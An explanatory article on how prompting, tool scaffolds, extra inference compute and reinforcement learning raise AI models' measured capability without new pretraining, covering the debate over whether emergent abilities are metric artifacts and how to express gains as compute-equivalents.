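# Sudden gains in measured AI capability without new pretraining

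## Pretraining, elicitation and the question of sudden jumps

An AI model's test scores can rise without anyone training a new model from scratch. A developer may find a better way to word the request, connect the model to a code editor or web browser, or train the existing model further. Researchers call this elicitation, which means drawing out what a model can do. An elicitation advance is a new method that raises scores without a new pretraining run. Many such advances bring modest gains, but a few have brought very large ones in a single step. Those large gains bear on an older dispute about whether AI abilities ever appear suddenly.

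### How developers build and run a model

Most of the systems in this dispute are large language models, neural networks that take in text and produce more text. A network's output depends on its weights, or parameters, which are numbers, often many billions of them, set during training.

Pretraining comes first and is usually the most general stage. The developer runs an enormous body of text through the network, and an algorithm keeps nudging the weights so that the network gives a higher probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next. As van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, put it formally, pretraining maximises

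$$L = \sum_i \log P(u_i \mid u_{i-k}, \dots, u_{i-1}; \Theta)$$

where $u_i$ is the token at position $i$, $k$ is the number of earlier tokens the network can see, and $\Theta$ stands for the weights. Nothing in the formula mentions arithmetic or debugging. Whatever skill a pretrained model has at either is a by-product of predicting text that contains them.

Pretraining is the slow and expensive part of developing a model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Researchers use a model's "scale" to mean the size of the training effort, measured in parameters, data or training compute (the number of arithmetic operations).

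Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text but does not reliably carry out requests. Post-training turns it into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on examples of good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses and an algorithm adjusts the weights according to a reward. The reward can come from human preferences, but in mathematics and programming a checking program can often supply it. The model writes several attempts at one problem, the checker gives each attempt +1 or −1, and the algorithm makes text like the successful attempts more probable. Reasoning-focused reinforcement learning applies this method to answers that contain long written working. Post-training has usually taken much less compute than pretraining. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*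 (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimates that fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% of the compute used for pretraining, though the survey predates today's reasoning models.

After training, people use the model, a stage called inference. The user supplies a prompt and the model generates a reply one token at a time, with its weights frozen. Worked examples in the prompt can improve the replies, but they don't change the weights. Inference compute is the computation used at this stage, and it grows when the model writes longer reasoning or makes more attempts.

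A model on its own can only output text. To let it act, engineers write a program around it called a scaffold or, increasingly, a harness. The scaffold assembles the prompts, runs the tools the model calls for (such as a search engine or a terminal), feeds the results back and trims the history when it grows too long. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more pretraining.

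### One bug, three set-ups

A software bug shows how much the set-up can matter. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a file of some 3,000 lines that classifies equations. For one class of equation, the code checks that every coefficient equals one and then labels the equation a sum of even powers, without checking that the powers match. The fix adds one condition to one line, and the difficulty is in finding that line.

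With a bare prompt, the user pastes in the bug report and some source files, asks for a correction, and gets one reply. The model cannot open another file or run the code. Yang and colleagues measured a version of this on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real bug reports from Python packages. A fix counts only if the project's tests then pass. A search program picked out the files that looked relevant, and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo wrote a patch in a single attempt. The model fixed 8 of the 300 bugs (2.67%).

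A reasoning prompt asks the model to write out what the error shows and what the root cause is before giving the fix. It adds no facts about the bug, but a language model takes its own earlier output as input, so the written working can change the final answer. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) tested this on 164 short programming problems, returning the error message to the model after each failure and allowing two rounds of repair. Over those rounds, Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, raised its share of solved problems by 6.7 percentage points when asked only for a corrected function and by 12.2 points when asked to reason step by step first. Some of that difference may be noise, because the model's scores before any repair ranged from 81.1% to 84.1% across runs that were identical up to that point. On other tasks the effect has been too large for noise of that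 size to explain. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, 2022) reports that adding "Let's think step by step" to a set of arithmetic word problems raised the accuracy of one unchanged model from 17.7% to 78.7%.

The third set-up is an agent loop with a terminal. The model outputs a command, the scaffold runs it and appends the result to the text, and the model outputs the next command. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the documentation for its coding agent, lists typical steps for fixing failing tests: run the tests, read the error output, search for the relevant source files, read them, edit the code, and run the tests again. In the equation example, the scaffold displayed part of the file with line numbers, and the model wrote that the code needed a check on the powers and issued a command replacing lines 404 to 407.

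On the same 300 bugs, GPT-4 Turbo with an ordinary Linux shell fixed 11%. When Yang and colleagues gave it an interface they had designed, with simpler commands for searching and editing and an automatic check that rejected malformed edits, it fixed 18%. The same weights solved 8 bugs in the weakest arrangement and 54 in the strongest. The average cost of a solved bug rose from 13 cents to $1.67 between those two, so the better interface also came with much more inference compute.

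### Measured and latent capability

Both percentages are GPT-4 Turbo's measured capability at fixing bugs. Measured capability is the score a model gets under a stated prompt, scaffold, tool set and compute budget. Latent capability is what the same weights could do under the best elicitation, whether or not anyone has found it yet. The difference between the two is the elicitation gap. A test score puts a lower bound on latent capability but not an upper bound. Before anyone had built the better interface, an evaluator using the single-reply set-up would have reported 2.67% and could not have known from that score that the model could reach 18%.

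Even the wording of a question affects a model's measured capability. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) put each question to models in several paraphrases and compared the share of questions that a model got right under every wording with the share it got right under at least one. Accuracy on the original wording fell between the two. The higher share is a rough guide to latent capability, but it probably overstates it somewhat, since several attempts at a question also give a model several chances of a lucky guess.

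Scaffolds produce wider differences, though some of the evidence is thin. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, solved 2% of a set of mobile-app programming tasks in one harness and 12% in another. The set had only 50 tasks, so the difference was between one solved task and six. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with the full one, which suggests that such tests partly measure how well the harness is connected to the benchmark. In the paper's own experiments, the direction of the harness effect changed with the model. The best scaffold may depend on the model and task.

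For these reasons, *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) argues that a claim about a model's capability describes only a test configuration if it leaves out how the model was elicited. Such omissions are common. In the paper's audit of published evaluations, only 21.2% of the full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether the reasoning mode was on or off.

### What stays fixed

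Every elicitation advance leaves the pretraining run alone. Whether it also leaves the weights alone depends on the method.

| Elicitation advance | What changes | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| New prompt | The text the model receives | Same |
| New tools or scaffold | The program around the model | Same, unless the developer also trains the model to use them |
| More inference compute | The length of the reasoning or the number of attempts | Same |
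| Reasoning-focused reinforcement learning | The model itself | Different |

*A Survey of LLM-based Software Repair* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) divides 66 bug-fixing systems in much the same way. Some get their repair skill mainly from task-specific training, while others depend on prompts, a procedure fixed by the designer, or a loop that the model directs. The distinction can blur in practice because, as *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) notes, some developers reportedly tune their models for a particular harness, so a model may already be fitted to its scaffold. The same paper notes that harness code changes much faster than developers retrain models, and that updating it can alter what an agent does even when the model stays the same.

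Reinforcement learning is hard to classify. It uses training compute, so scale is fixed only in the sense that the number of parameters and the pretraining run do not change. It also changes the weights, so it could be drawing out an ability the model already had or adding a new one. Nathan Lambert defends the first view in Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*. He compares a base model to a Formula 1 car whose chassis and engine stay the same all season while the team makes it faster by improving the aerodynamics. He reports that better post-training raised the average score of one small open model, OLMoE, from 35 to 48 on his team's evaluations, with most of the pretraining unchanged. His strongest evidence is that reinforcement learning on a few thousand mathematics problems can outdo fine-tuning on millions of worked solutions, which would be odd if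 the model were learning the subject from scratch. But he grants that post-training can teach new skills, and that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new.

### Emergent abilities, and jumps without growth

The dispute about sudden jumps began with abilities that appeared in larger models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They plotted test scores against training compute and looked for curves that stay near random guessing up to some threshold and then climb well above it. The GPT-3 family's scores on simple arithmetic, for instance, stayed close to zero across several orders of magnitude of compute, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations, in a model with 13 billion parameters. They argued that the rise could not have been predicted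 by extrapolating from the smaller models.

Their list of emergent abilities includes some elicitation methods. They found that asking for step-by-step reasoning beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with about 10²³ operations or more. Even for these methods, they plotted results against scale to show how large a model has to be before the method helps. A year later Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that the sharp rises mostly come from the choice of scoring metric, and that the underlying improvement is smooth.

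The answer matters for AI safety because much of safety testing depends on warning time. A common plan is to look for precursors, weaker abilities that should appear before a dangerous one, and to stop development when a model displays them. *Declare and Justify* (2024) points out that this assumes a large enough gap, in time and in compute, between the precursor and the danger. Testers can hope to catch a capability that climbs smoothly, but if it jumps, a model may pass one round of tests comfortably and be past the danger point by the next. Elicitation advances can also come after testing has ended, and from people other than the developer. METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, therefore suggests a safety margin for later enhancements, including those by outsiders who have stolen a model's weights. If a developer has published the weights, nobody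 can recall them when such an enhancement is found.

Wei and colleagues' curves, and the criticism of them, concern how scores change as models get bigger. GPT-4 Turbo went from solving 8 bugs to solving 54 without getting bigger. If sudden gains with scale are an artifact of the metric, does that tell us anything about sudden gains in a model whose size hasn't changed?

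## The metric-artifact explanation of emergent abilities

The metric-artifact explanation attributes sudden leaps in measured ability to scoring rules that respond nonlinearly or discontinuously to small changes in a model's error rate. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) made this argument in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*

### From per-token loss to exact match

The argument starts from a well-documented regularity. As the models in a family get bigger, their error at predicting the next token falls smoothly, roughly as a power law. For a model with $N$ parameters, Schaeffer and colleagues write the per-token loss as

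$$\ell(N) = \left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $c$ is a positive constant and $\alpha$ is negative, so the loss shrinks as $N$ grows. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token. Undoing the logarithm yields the chance $p$ that the model gets a single token right:

$$p = \exp(-\ell(N))$$

This chance also rises smoothly with $N$. Now suppose the task is addition and the correct answer is $L$ tokens long. Under exact match, an answer scores 1 if every token is correct and 0 otherwise. If the model has the same chance $p$ on each token, independently of the others, then

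$$\text{exact match} \approx p^L$$

A researcher could instead count the mistakes. Token edit distance is the number of tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the correct one. Its expected value is roughly $L(1-p)$. For a five-token answer, the two metrics give very different pictures of the same models:

| Chance of a correct token | Per-token loss | Exact match | Expected wrong tokens |
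|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.03% | 4.0 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 33% | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 77% | 0.25 |

For a five-token answer, raising per-token accuracy $p$ from 0.2 to 0.5 removes 1.5 wrong tokens on average, and so does raising it from 0.5 to 0.8. The exact-match score, $p^L$ for an answer of $L$ tokens, rises by about 3 percentage points over the first range and 30 over the second. For five tokens, its slope, $Lp^{L-1}$, is 0.008 at $p = 0.2$ and about 4 at $p = 0.95$, while the expected number of errors falls at a constant rate as $p$ increases.

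Small test sets make the effect look stronger. A model with $p = 0.2$ gets about one answer in 3,000 completely right, so it would very probably score zero on a test of 100 questions, and the researcher might conclude that it cannot add. The number of large models the researcher can test also matters. The GPT-3 models that Schaeffer and colleagues could query had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. With no model between the last two, even a gradual improvement over that range would look like a single step.

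Multiple-choice tests produce jumps in another way. A model usually scores 1 on a question if it gives the correct option its highest probability, and 0 otherwise. If there are two options and the model's probability for the correct one rises from 49% to 51%, its score jumps from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which for two options is the squared difference between 1 and the correct option's probability, would fall only from 0.260 to 0.240.

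The derivation is deliberately rough. It treats the chances of getting different tokens right as independent, which is an acknowledged simplification, and it uses the power law only for illustration. The argument requires the loss to fall smoothly and the metric to distort it.

### Rescoring the same answers

Arithmetic in the GPT-3 family was one of the best-known examples of emergence, so Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on it. They had the models multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. Under exact match, accuracy on problems with four- or five-digit answers rose sharply with model size. When the researchers rescored the same answers by token edit distance, performance improved steadily with size.

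They then kept exact match but generated more test questions. Every model, including the smallest, now scored above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as $p^L$ predicts. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, object that the logarithmic vertical axis in the plot of this result makes the curve look smoother than it is. On the longer answers, accuracy still rises from under 10% to nearly 100% as the models approach 100 billion parameters. That description is fair, but the formula predicts a steep rise in exact match. The larger test set was evidence against a different claim, that the small models could not do the task at all.

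Schaeffer and colleagues also checked BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. If emergence were a property of the models, it should appear under any reasonable metric. They searched for it with a score that divides the total range of a model family's results by the typical change from one model size to the next. At most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence. Of the emergent abilities in a list that Jason Wei had annotated by hand, over 92% appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade.

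The 8% of abilities outside the 92% figure were annotated under other metrics, and nobody had rescored them to see whether the jump remained. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) nonetheless cites the figure as evidence that these abilities remain emergent. The count also depends on how often BIG-Bench tasks use each metric, although many tasks have several. Berti and colleagues find the automated search's cut-off of 100 too strict. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get an emergence score of only 8.5, though most people would call the rise from 20% to 90% a jump.

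The researchers could rescore only one other model family, Google's LaMDA, whose outputs were available through BIG-Bench. They picked tasks on which LaMDA seemed to show emergence under the multiple-choice grade, and the jumps disappeared when they applied the Brier score instead. The test covered very few tasks, and other researchers dispute what the Brier score measured, as described below.

In their last test, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to create emergent abilities in image models, where nobody had reported any, by choosing the metric. They trained small networks called autoencoders to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the images whose error was below a fixed cut-off, a sudden "ability" to reconstruct images appeared. They found similar jumps in networks that classify handwritten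 characters when they gave credit only if a network classified every character in a set correctly. These experiments show that a metric can produce a jump, but not that it did so in any particular language model.

### What the paper claims and what it leaves open

The claim applies "for a particular task and model family, when analyzing fixed model outputs", which means that the researcher rescores answers the models have already given. Schaeffer and colleagues also define the emergent abilities they doubt as sharp and unpredictable changes "as a function of model scale".

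"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" concludes that some previously reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages. Its limitations section says explicitly that this is not a claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities. The May 2023 preprint called metric choice "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities, while the published version says only that it is possibly responsible for some of them. The published version also allows that other cases could have different explanations. The power law itself might have breaks, or a task might need a combination of separate skills that only larger networks have room to learn.

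They also don't claim to have checked every model. PaLM 1, Gopher and Chinchilla, large models with reported emergent abilities, were private at the time. And they don't say that smooth metrics are the right ones. They write that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences, and they knew of no study of whether people's judgements of a model have thresholds.

### When only the right answer counts

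Jason Wei, the lead author of the original emergence paper, devotes most of his reply to that last point. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, he accepts that some jumps turn into smooth curves under another metric but denies that this makes them unimportant. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but giving it partial credit is of little use, and any rule for doing so would be arbitrary. Berti and colleagues make the same complaint about token edit distance. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, so an answer of 2724 is off by 7,000, but token edit distance counts it as a one-token error.

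These objections concern what a score is for. Token edit distance may be a poor measure of arithmetic skill and still be good evidence that the models' outputs changed gradually. But gradual change doesn't help a user who needs the whole answer to be right. Both sides can therefore accept the same curves. Their substantive disagreement is about whether someone who tracked the smooth metric in small models could have predicted when the exact-match score would rise sharply.

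Wei thought this was an open question. His team had found that loss on a task improved in small models while their accuracy stayed near chance, but the team could not use the loss to predict when accuracy would rise. He also pointed to cases where a softer metric doesn't remove the jump. On a task of transliterating text into the phonetic alphabet, the loss has a large kink, and several BIG-Bench metrics that give partial credit rise sharply at the same model size as the stricter ones.

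The computer scientist Boaz Barak offered a more sympathetic version of the objection in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, on the Windows on Theory blog. In his example, an athlete training to clear a one-metre hurdle jumps a little higher each week. The height rises smoothly, but the chance of clearing the hurdle goes from almost zero to almost one over a short period. The curve is abrupt because it measures success at a fixed height, but clearing that height is still the athlete's goal.

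Barak thinks many real tasks are like this, particularly those that involve long reasoning, because the model must get a whole series of steps right. Success then depends on per-step reliability, the probability that a model gets one step right. If a task has 20 steps that must all succeed and the chances are independent, a model with 90% per-step reliability finishes it 12% of the time. A model with 95% finishes it 36% of the time, and one with 99% finishes it 82% of the time. Exact match follows the same arithmetic, with tokens in place of steps. But researchers can use this arithmetic to forecast only if they know the steps, and Barak notes that people often can't break a hard task into simpler parts before they have solved it. Researchers might predict a model's loss precisely and still be unable to say which new tasks it will manage with ten times the compute.

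Later work by all three of the mirage paper's authors, with other colleagues, supports some of this pessimism. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) examined how five model families performed on individual questions from twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. They first measured the log-probability a model gives to the correct answer among everything it could write. For about 90% of the questions in one science benchmark, this had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute. When they considered only the listed options, rescaling their probabilities to sum to one, the share of questions with a correlation above 0.75 fell to about 40%. Converting the result to accuracy reduced the share further.

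To predict whether a model will choose the correct option, a forecaster has to know how the probabilities of the wrong options change as well. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 0.10 and the most likely wrong option 0.05, and a larger model gives them 0.20 and 0.25. The larger model gives the correct option twice the probability but now picks the wrong one. The Brier score is continuous but also depends on the wrong options, and switching to it did not restore the lost predictability. A continuous metric can therefore remove a jump from a plot without making performance much easier to predict.

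### Thresholds in pretraining loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted test performance against pretraining loss instead of model size, because two models of the same size can differ greatly if one has trained on far more text. They trained more than 30 models of 300 million to 32 billion parameters from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on twelve datasets.

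Models with the same pretraining loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. On eight of the datasets, performance improved steadily from the start as the loss fell. The other four were two sets of exam questions (MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese) and the English and Chinese versions of a set of school mathematics problems. On these, the models did no better than random guessing until the loss reached about 2.2, and then improved. Du and colleagues therefore define an ability as emergent if models with higher pretraining loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. They write normalised performance as $f(\ell)$ when the loss $\ell$ is below a threshold $\eta$ and as zero otherwise, where $f$ increases as the loss falls.

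To test whether the threshold came from the metric, they rescored the two exam datasets with the probability of the correct option and with the Brier score. The threshold did not move. The Brier score did improve somewhat before the threshold, but they argue that this improvement had nothing to do with knowing the answers. On a four-option test, a model that is always certain of option A gets a Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. A model that gives every option 25% gets 0.75, even though it uses no more information from the question. Only a score below 0.75 indicates real knowledge, and the models did not score that low until the loss passed the threshold. They apply the same reasoning to the LaMDA test, where by their reconstruction only the largest model beat random guessing. If so, the smooth curves for LaMDA partly show small models learning to spread probability more evenly across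 the options.

This is the strongest direct reply to the LaMDA result, but performance past 2.2 climbs gradually rather than leaping. Du and colleagues found a point where improvement begins, which supports Wei's claim that the flat part of the curve doesn't predict what follows. The finding gives less support to the idea that models gain an ability all at once. The 2.2 value is also specific to their tokenizer and training text, so it can't be used as a general warning threshold.

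Even within one model, loss may not reliably predict test performance. Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Elhady and colleagues, who continued training Meta's Llama 2 7B to adapt it to Basque. They trained one version only on Basque and the other on Basque mixed with 20% English. Both ended up almost equally good at predicting Basque text, but the mixed version gained eight points on multiple-choice tests between training steps 2,000 and 4,000, while the Basque-only version never made a similar jump. Without English, the model had quickly lost its ability to learn from examples in the prompt, and its loss on Basque did not reflect this.

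### What survives a change of metric

By 2026 researchers were routinely checking for the artifact. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that metric choice explains some reported cases of emergence but not others.

The disagreement may be partly due to chance, because training begins from random weights and researchers usually train only one model of each size. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 small networks at each size to add numbers, changing only the random seed, and tested them on longer numbers than they had seen in training. At many sizes, the networks split into those that had learned to handle longer numbers and those that had not, with few in between. The share that succeeded rose gradually with network size. A researcher who trained one network per size could therefore see either a sudden jump or a fairly smooth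 climb, depending on which group each network fell into.

To test whether exact match had created the two groups, they replaced it with the highest loss on any single token of the answer, a continuous measure of how close the network came to getting everything right. The two groups remained. They also took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, reset its last layers at random in 80 different ways, and trained each version further on news text with 10% exam questions. Some versions could not produce an answer in the required format and scored near zero, while the rest scored at or above random guessing. This split also persisted under a continuous loss. A model three times as large learned the format every time. On this account, the jump in an individual model is real, and the probability that training succeeds changes smoothly. However, the evidence comes from toy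 networks and partly reset models, because training a leading model 80 times is too expensive.

Other researchers have observed abilities appearing during a single training run. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied copies of Pythia, a set of small open models, saved throughout training. In a task that required copying a pattern, the probability of the correct token stayed very small for a long time, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. That probability is a continuous metric for a single token, so the $p^L$ effect can't explain the jump. The rise coincided with a change in the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens it draws on. Forcing the later attention patterns onto the copy saved just before the jump recovered most of the gain. Larger models made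 the jump earlier and more reliably. However, the models had at most 410 million parameters, and the jumps were measured over training time rather than model size.

*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) reports a milder version of the same pattern for grammar. The models' preference for grammatical sentences over ungrammatical ones, measured as a difference in log-probability, grew mostly during the same period of training as their accuracy, while overall training loss fell smoothly. The mirage argument depends on per-token error changing smoothly on the task being measured. A smooth overall loss doesn't guarantee this, because an average over billions of tokens can hide a fast change in one skill.

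Berti and colleagues describe two further studies from 2025 with conflicting results. Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into a large body of web text and found that models below a certain size memorised almost none of the biographies, while larger models did memorise them. The transition also appeared in the loss, a continuous metric. Sun and Wang analysed several thousand models from a public leaderboard and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. But they pooled models with different designs and training data. If each family has its threshold at a different size, averaging over families would smooth out the transitions, as averaging over random seeds did for Zhao and colleagues.

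A few critics think the argument about curves is misplaced. In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, Havlík (2025) argues that debates over metrics and loss thresholds miss the nature of emergence. He thinks it lies in how a network's simple parts combine to produce abilities that none of them has alone. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), whose standard Berti and colleagues adopt, ask for evidence of a new internal mechanism that explains the behaviour. By that test, the shape of a curve alone cannot establish emergence or rule it out.

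## How to measure the size of a jump

GPT-4 Turbo fixed 2.67% of bugs in its weakest set-up and 18% in its strongest. That is a gain of about 15 percentage points, or nearly sevenfold, but neither figure is easy to compare with a gain on another test. One solution is to convert gains into a common unit, the extra training compute that would have produced the same improvement. But this measures only the size of a jump, and people who call a jump "abrupt" often mean more than its size.

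### Large, fast and unpredicted

A change is large if performance ends up far from where it began. It is fast if it happens over a short range of the variable on the horizontal axis. It is unpredicted if earlier data gave no good reason to expect it. The emergent abilities that Schaeffer and colleagues doubted were supposed to be both fast and unpredicted.

Jumps often have some of these properties but not others. For instance, success on multi-step tasks climbs steeply, but anyone who knows the steps and the trend in per-step reliability can predict the climb. Other changes are large without being fast. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, with LSTMs, an older type. The LSTMs needed about 8 times as much training compute as the transformers to reach one level of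 loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower level. The gap widened gradually as the networks grew.

How unexpected a change looks also depends on the forecaster's choices. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (AI Impacts, 2015) examined 38 historical trends in technology and measured each jump by how many years ahead of the extrapolated past trend it arrived. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years early in energy released per weight of explosive, but did not clearly improve the cost-effectiveness of explosives. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years early if the forecaster assumes ship sizes were growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 if they were growing hyperbolically.

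### A jump needs an axis

Whether a gain is fast depends on what the horizontal axis measures. In the dispute about emergence, that axis was model size or training compute. On such a plot, GPT-4 Turbo's two scores lie on the same vertical line, because both come from the same pretrained model. When two models of different sizes have very different scores, a researcher can train a model of intermediate size and measure its score. A change of prompt or tool leaves size and pretraining the same, so there are no intermediate points to test and the steepness of the gain is undefined on this axis.

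The same change can look gradual on another axis. DeepMind's AlphaCode, a programming system, generates many candidate programs for each problem and submits ten of them. Davidson and colleagues calculate from its published results that a version with 300 million parameters and a million candidates outperformed one that was trained with about 100 times as much compute but generated only a thousand candidates. The improvement from extra candidates is a vertical step when plotted against training compute, but when plotted against the number of candidates it rises gradually from a thousand to a million, with measurements at 10,000 and 100,000. Switching to a new prompt of the same length would have no intermediate points on either axis.

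Gains from reinforcement learning can be plotted against the compute used for it, since developers can save and test a model at many points during training. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that small training runs accurately predicted the performance of runs with up to 100 times as much compute. The choice of metric mattered here too, because a variant of the Elo rating used in chess was much more predictable than the average reward. The experiments involved agents in two simulated environments, one of them the game Craftax, so they are only indirect evidence about language models.

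Almost any advance looks sudden when plotted against calendar time at a fine enough resolution, because companies release models and methods on particular days. A more informative measure is how much ordinary progress would have produced the same gain.

### The compute-equivalent gain

Davidson and colleagues express an improvement as a multiple of training compute. They call this multiple the compute-equivalent gain and define it in four steps:

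1. Measure the performance $p$ of a model trained with compute $C$, without the enhancement. The training should be efficient enough that $C$ is the least compute that achieves $p$.
2. Measure the performance $p^*$ of a model trained with the same compute $C$, with the enhancement.
3. Estimate $C'$, the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach $p^*$.
4. Divide $C'$ by $C$.

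A gain of 5 means the enhancement helped as much as training with five times the compute would have. The definition works without the missing intermediate points because it converts the vertical step at $C$ into a horizontal distance, from $C$ to $C'$, along the curve for ordinary models.

In their 2023 survey, Davidson and colleagues sorted enhancements into five kinds and estimated gains for examples of each.

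| Kind | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of pretraining | Inference cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer, a model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Above 20 on facts, mathematics and dates; none on translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Chain of thought (step-by-step reasoning) | Above 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
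| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that searches over possible actions | Above 10 on programming | None | 80 times |
| Choosing among solutions | A second model picks the best of 100 answers | Above 26 on mathematics | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Better training data | Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 on general science tests; above 67 on harder mathematics | 10% | Unchanged |

Most of the gains that could be estimated were worth more than 5 times the compute, and the extra training was usually cheap. For comparison, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that most of the improvements leading companies regularly discover are worth about 1.2 times the compute, some about 2 times, and a few about 10 times.

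The survey's models, such as GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, are several generations old, so its figures are now mainly of historical interest. They were also rough at the time, because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and took their data from other researchers' papers, which rarely tested enough model sizes to find $C'$ exactly. Many of the estimates are therefore lower bounds. For example, a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model that used a second model to choose among its answers beat a 175-billion-parameter one that did not. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain had to be above 26.

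These estimates are less conservative than the term "lower bound" suggests. Researchers tend to publish benchmarks where their method does well, and when a benchmark allowed several comparisons, Davidson and colleagues usually kept the one with the highest gain. The figure for chain of thought came from PaLM models of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. The largest had trained on too little text for its size, which made extra compute look less useful than it was and so inflated the gain. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with a different family of models, they got gains of only 1.2 to 2 on seven of eight tests. Those tests were also less mathematical, which probably explains part of the difference.

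In *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025) pretrained five models of different sizes, then let each one look up passages in its training text collection while answering questions. They fitted a curve to the models' scores without lookup on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and used it to estimate how much compute would be needed to match each score with lookup. From the smallest model to the largest, lookup was equivalent to multiplying compute by 5.3, 7.2, 4.7, 4.2 and 2.9. Even in this controlled experiment, the gain varied across model sizes and was lowest for the largest model.

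### Why the metric's curvature drops out

The compute-equivalent gain has a property that bears directly on the metric-artifact explanation. Suppose that a single quantity $q$, such as per-step reliability, determines the score. Let $q_0(C)$ be its value for an ordinary model trained with compute $C$, and assume that it rises steadily with $C$. Let $q_1(C)$ be its value for a model trained with the same compute plus the enhancement. Then $C'$ is the solution of

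$$q_0(C') = q_1(C)$$

Researchers observe a score $g(q)$ instead of $q$ itself, so they look for the compute at which the scores match:

$$g(q_0(C')) = g(q_1(C))$$

If $g$ is strictly increasing, two scores are equal if and only if the underlying values of $q$ are equal, so $C'$ is the same whichever strictly increasing $g$ the researcher uses. The same holds for strictly decreasing functions, such as a count of errors.

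Here is an invented example with a 20-step task, in which the enhancement raises per-step reliability from 0.80 to 0.95:

| Model | Per-step reliability | Chance that all 20 steps succeed | Expected failed steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, compute $C$ | 0.80 | 1.2% | 4.0 |
| Ordinary, compute $3C$ | 0.88 | 7.8% | 2.4 |
| Ordinary, compute $10C$ | 0.95 | 36% | 1.0 |
| Enhanced, compute $C$ | 0.95 | 36% | 1.0 |

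The enhancement makes the model about 31 times as likely to succeed completely and raises its per-step reliability by 15 percentage points. In every column, the enhanced model matches the ordinary one trained with $10C$, so the gain is equivalent to 10 times the training compute. A nonlinear metric can change how large that gain looks, but it can't produce a gain where none exists.

In the example, going from $3C$ to $10C$ raises the chance of complete success from 8% to 36%, although compute grows only about threefold. Where the curve is steep, a modest gain can raise the score sharply, so a large rise in the score doesn't establish a large gain without an estimate of $C'$.

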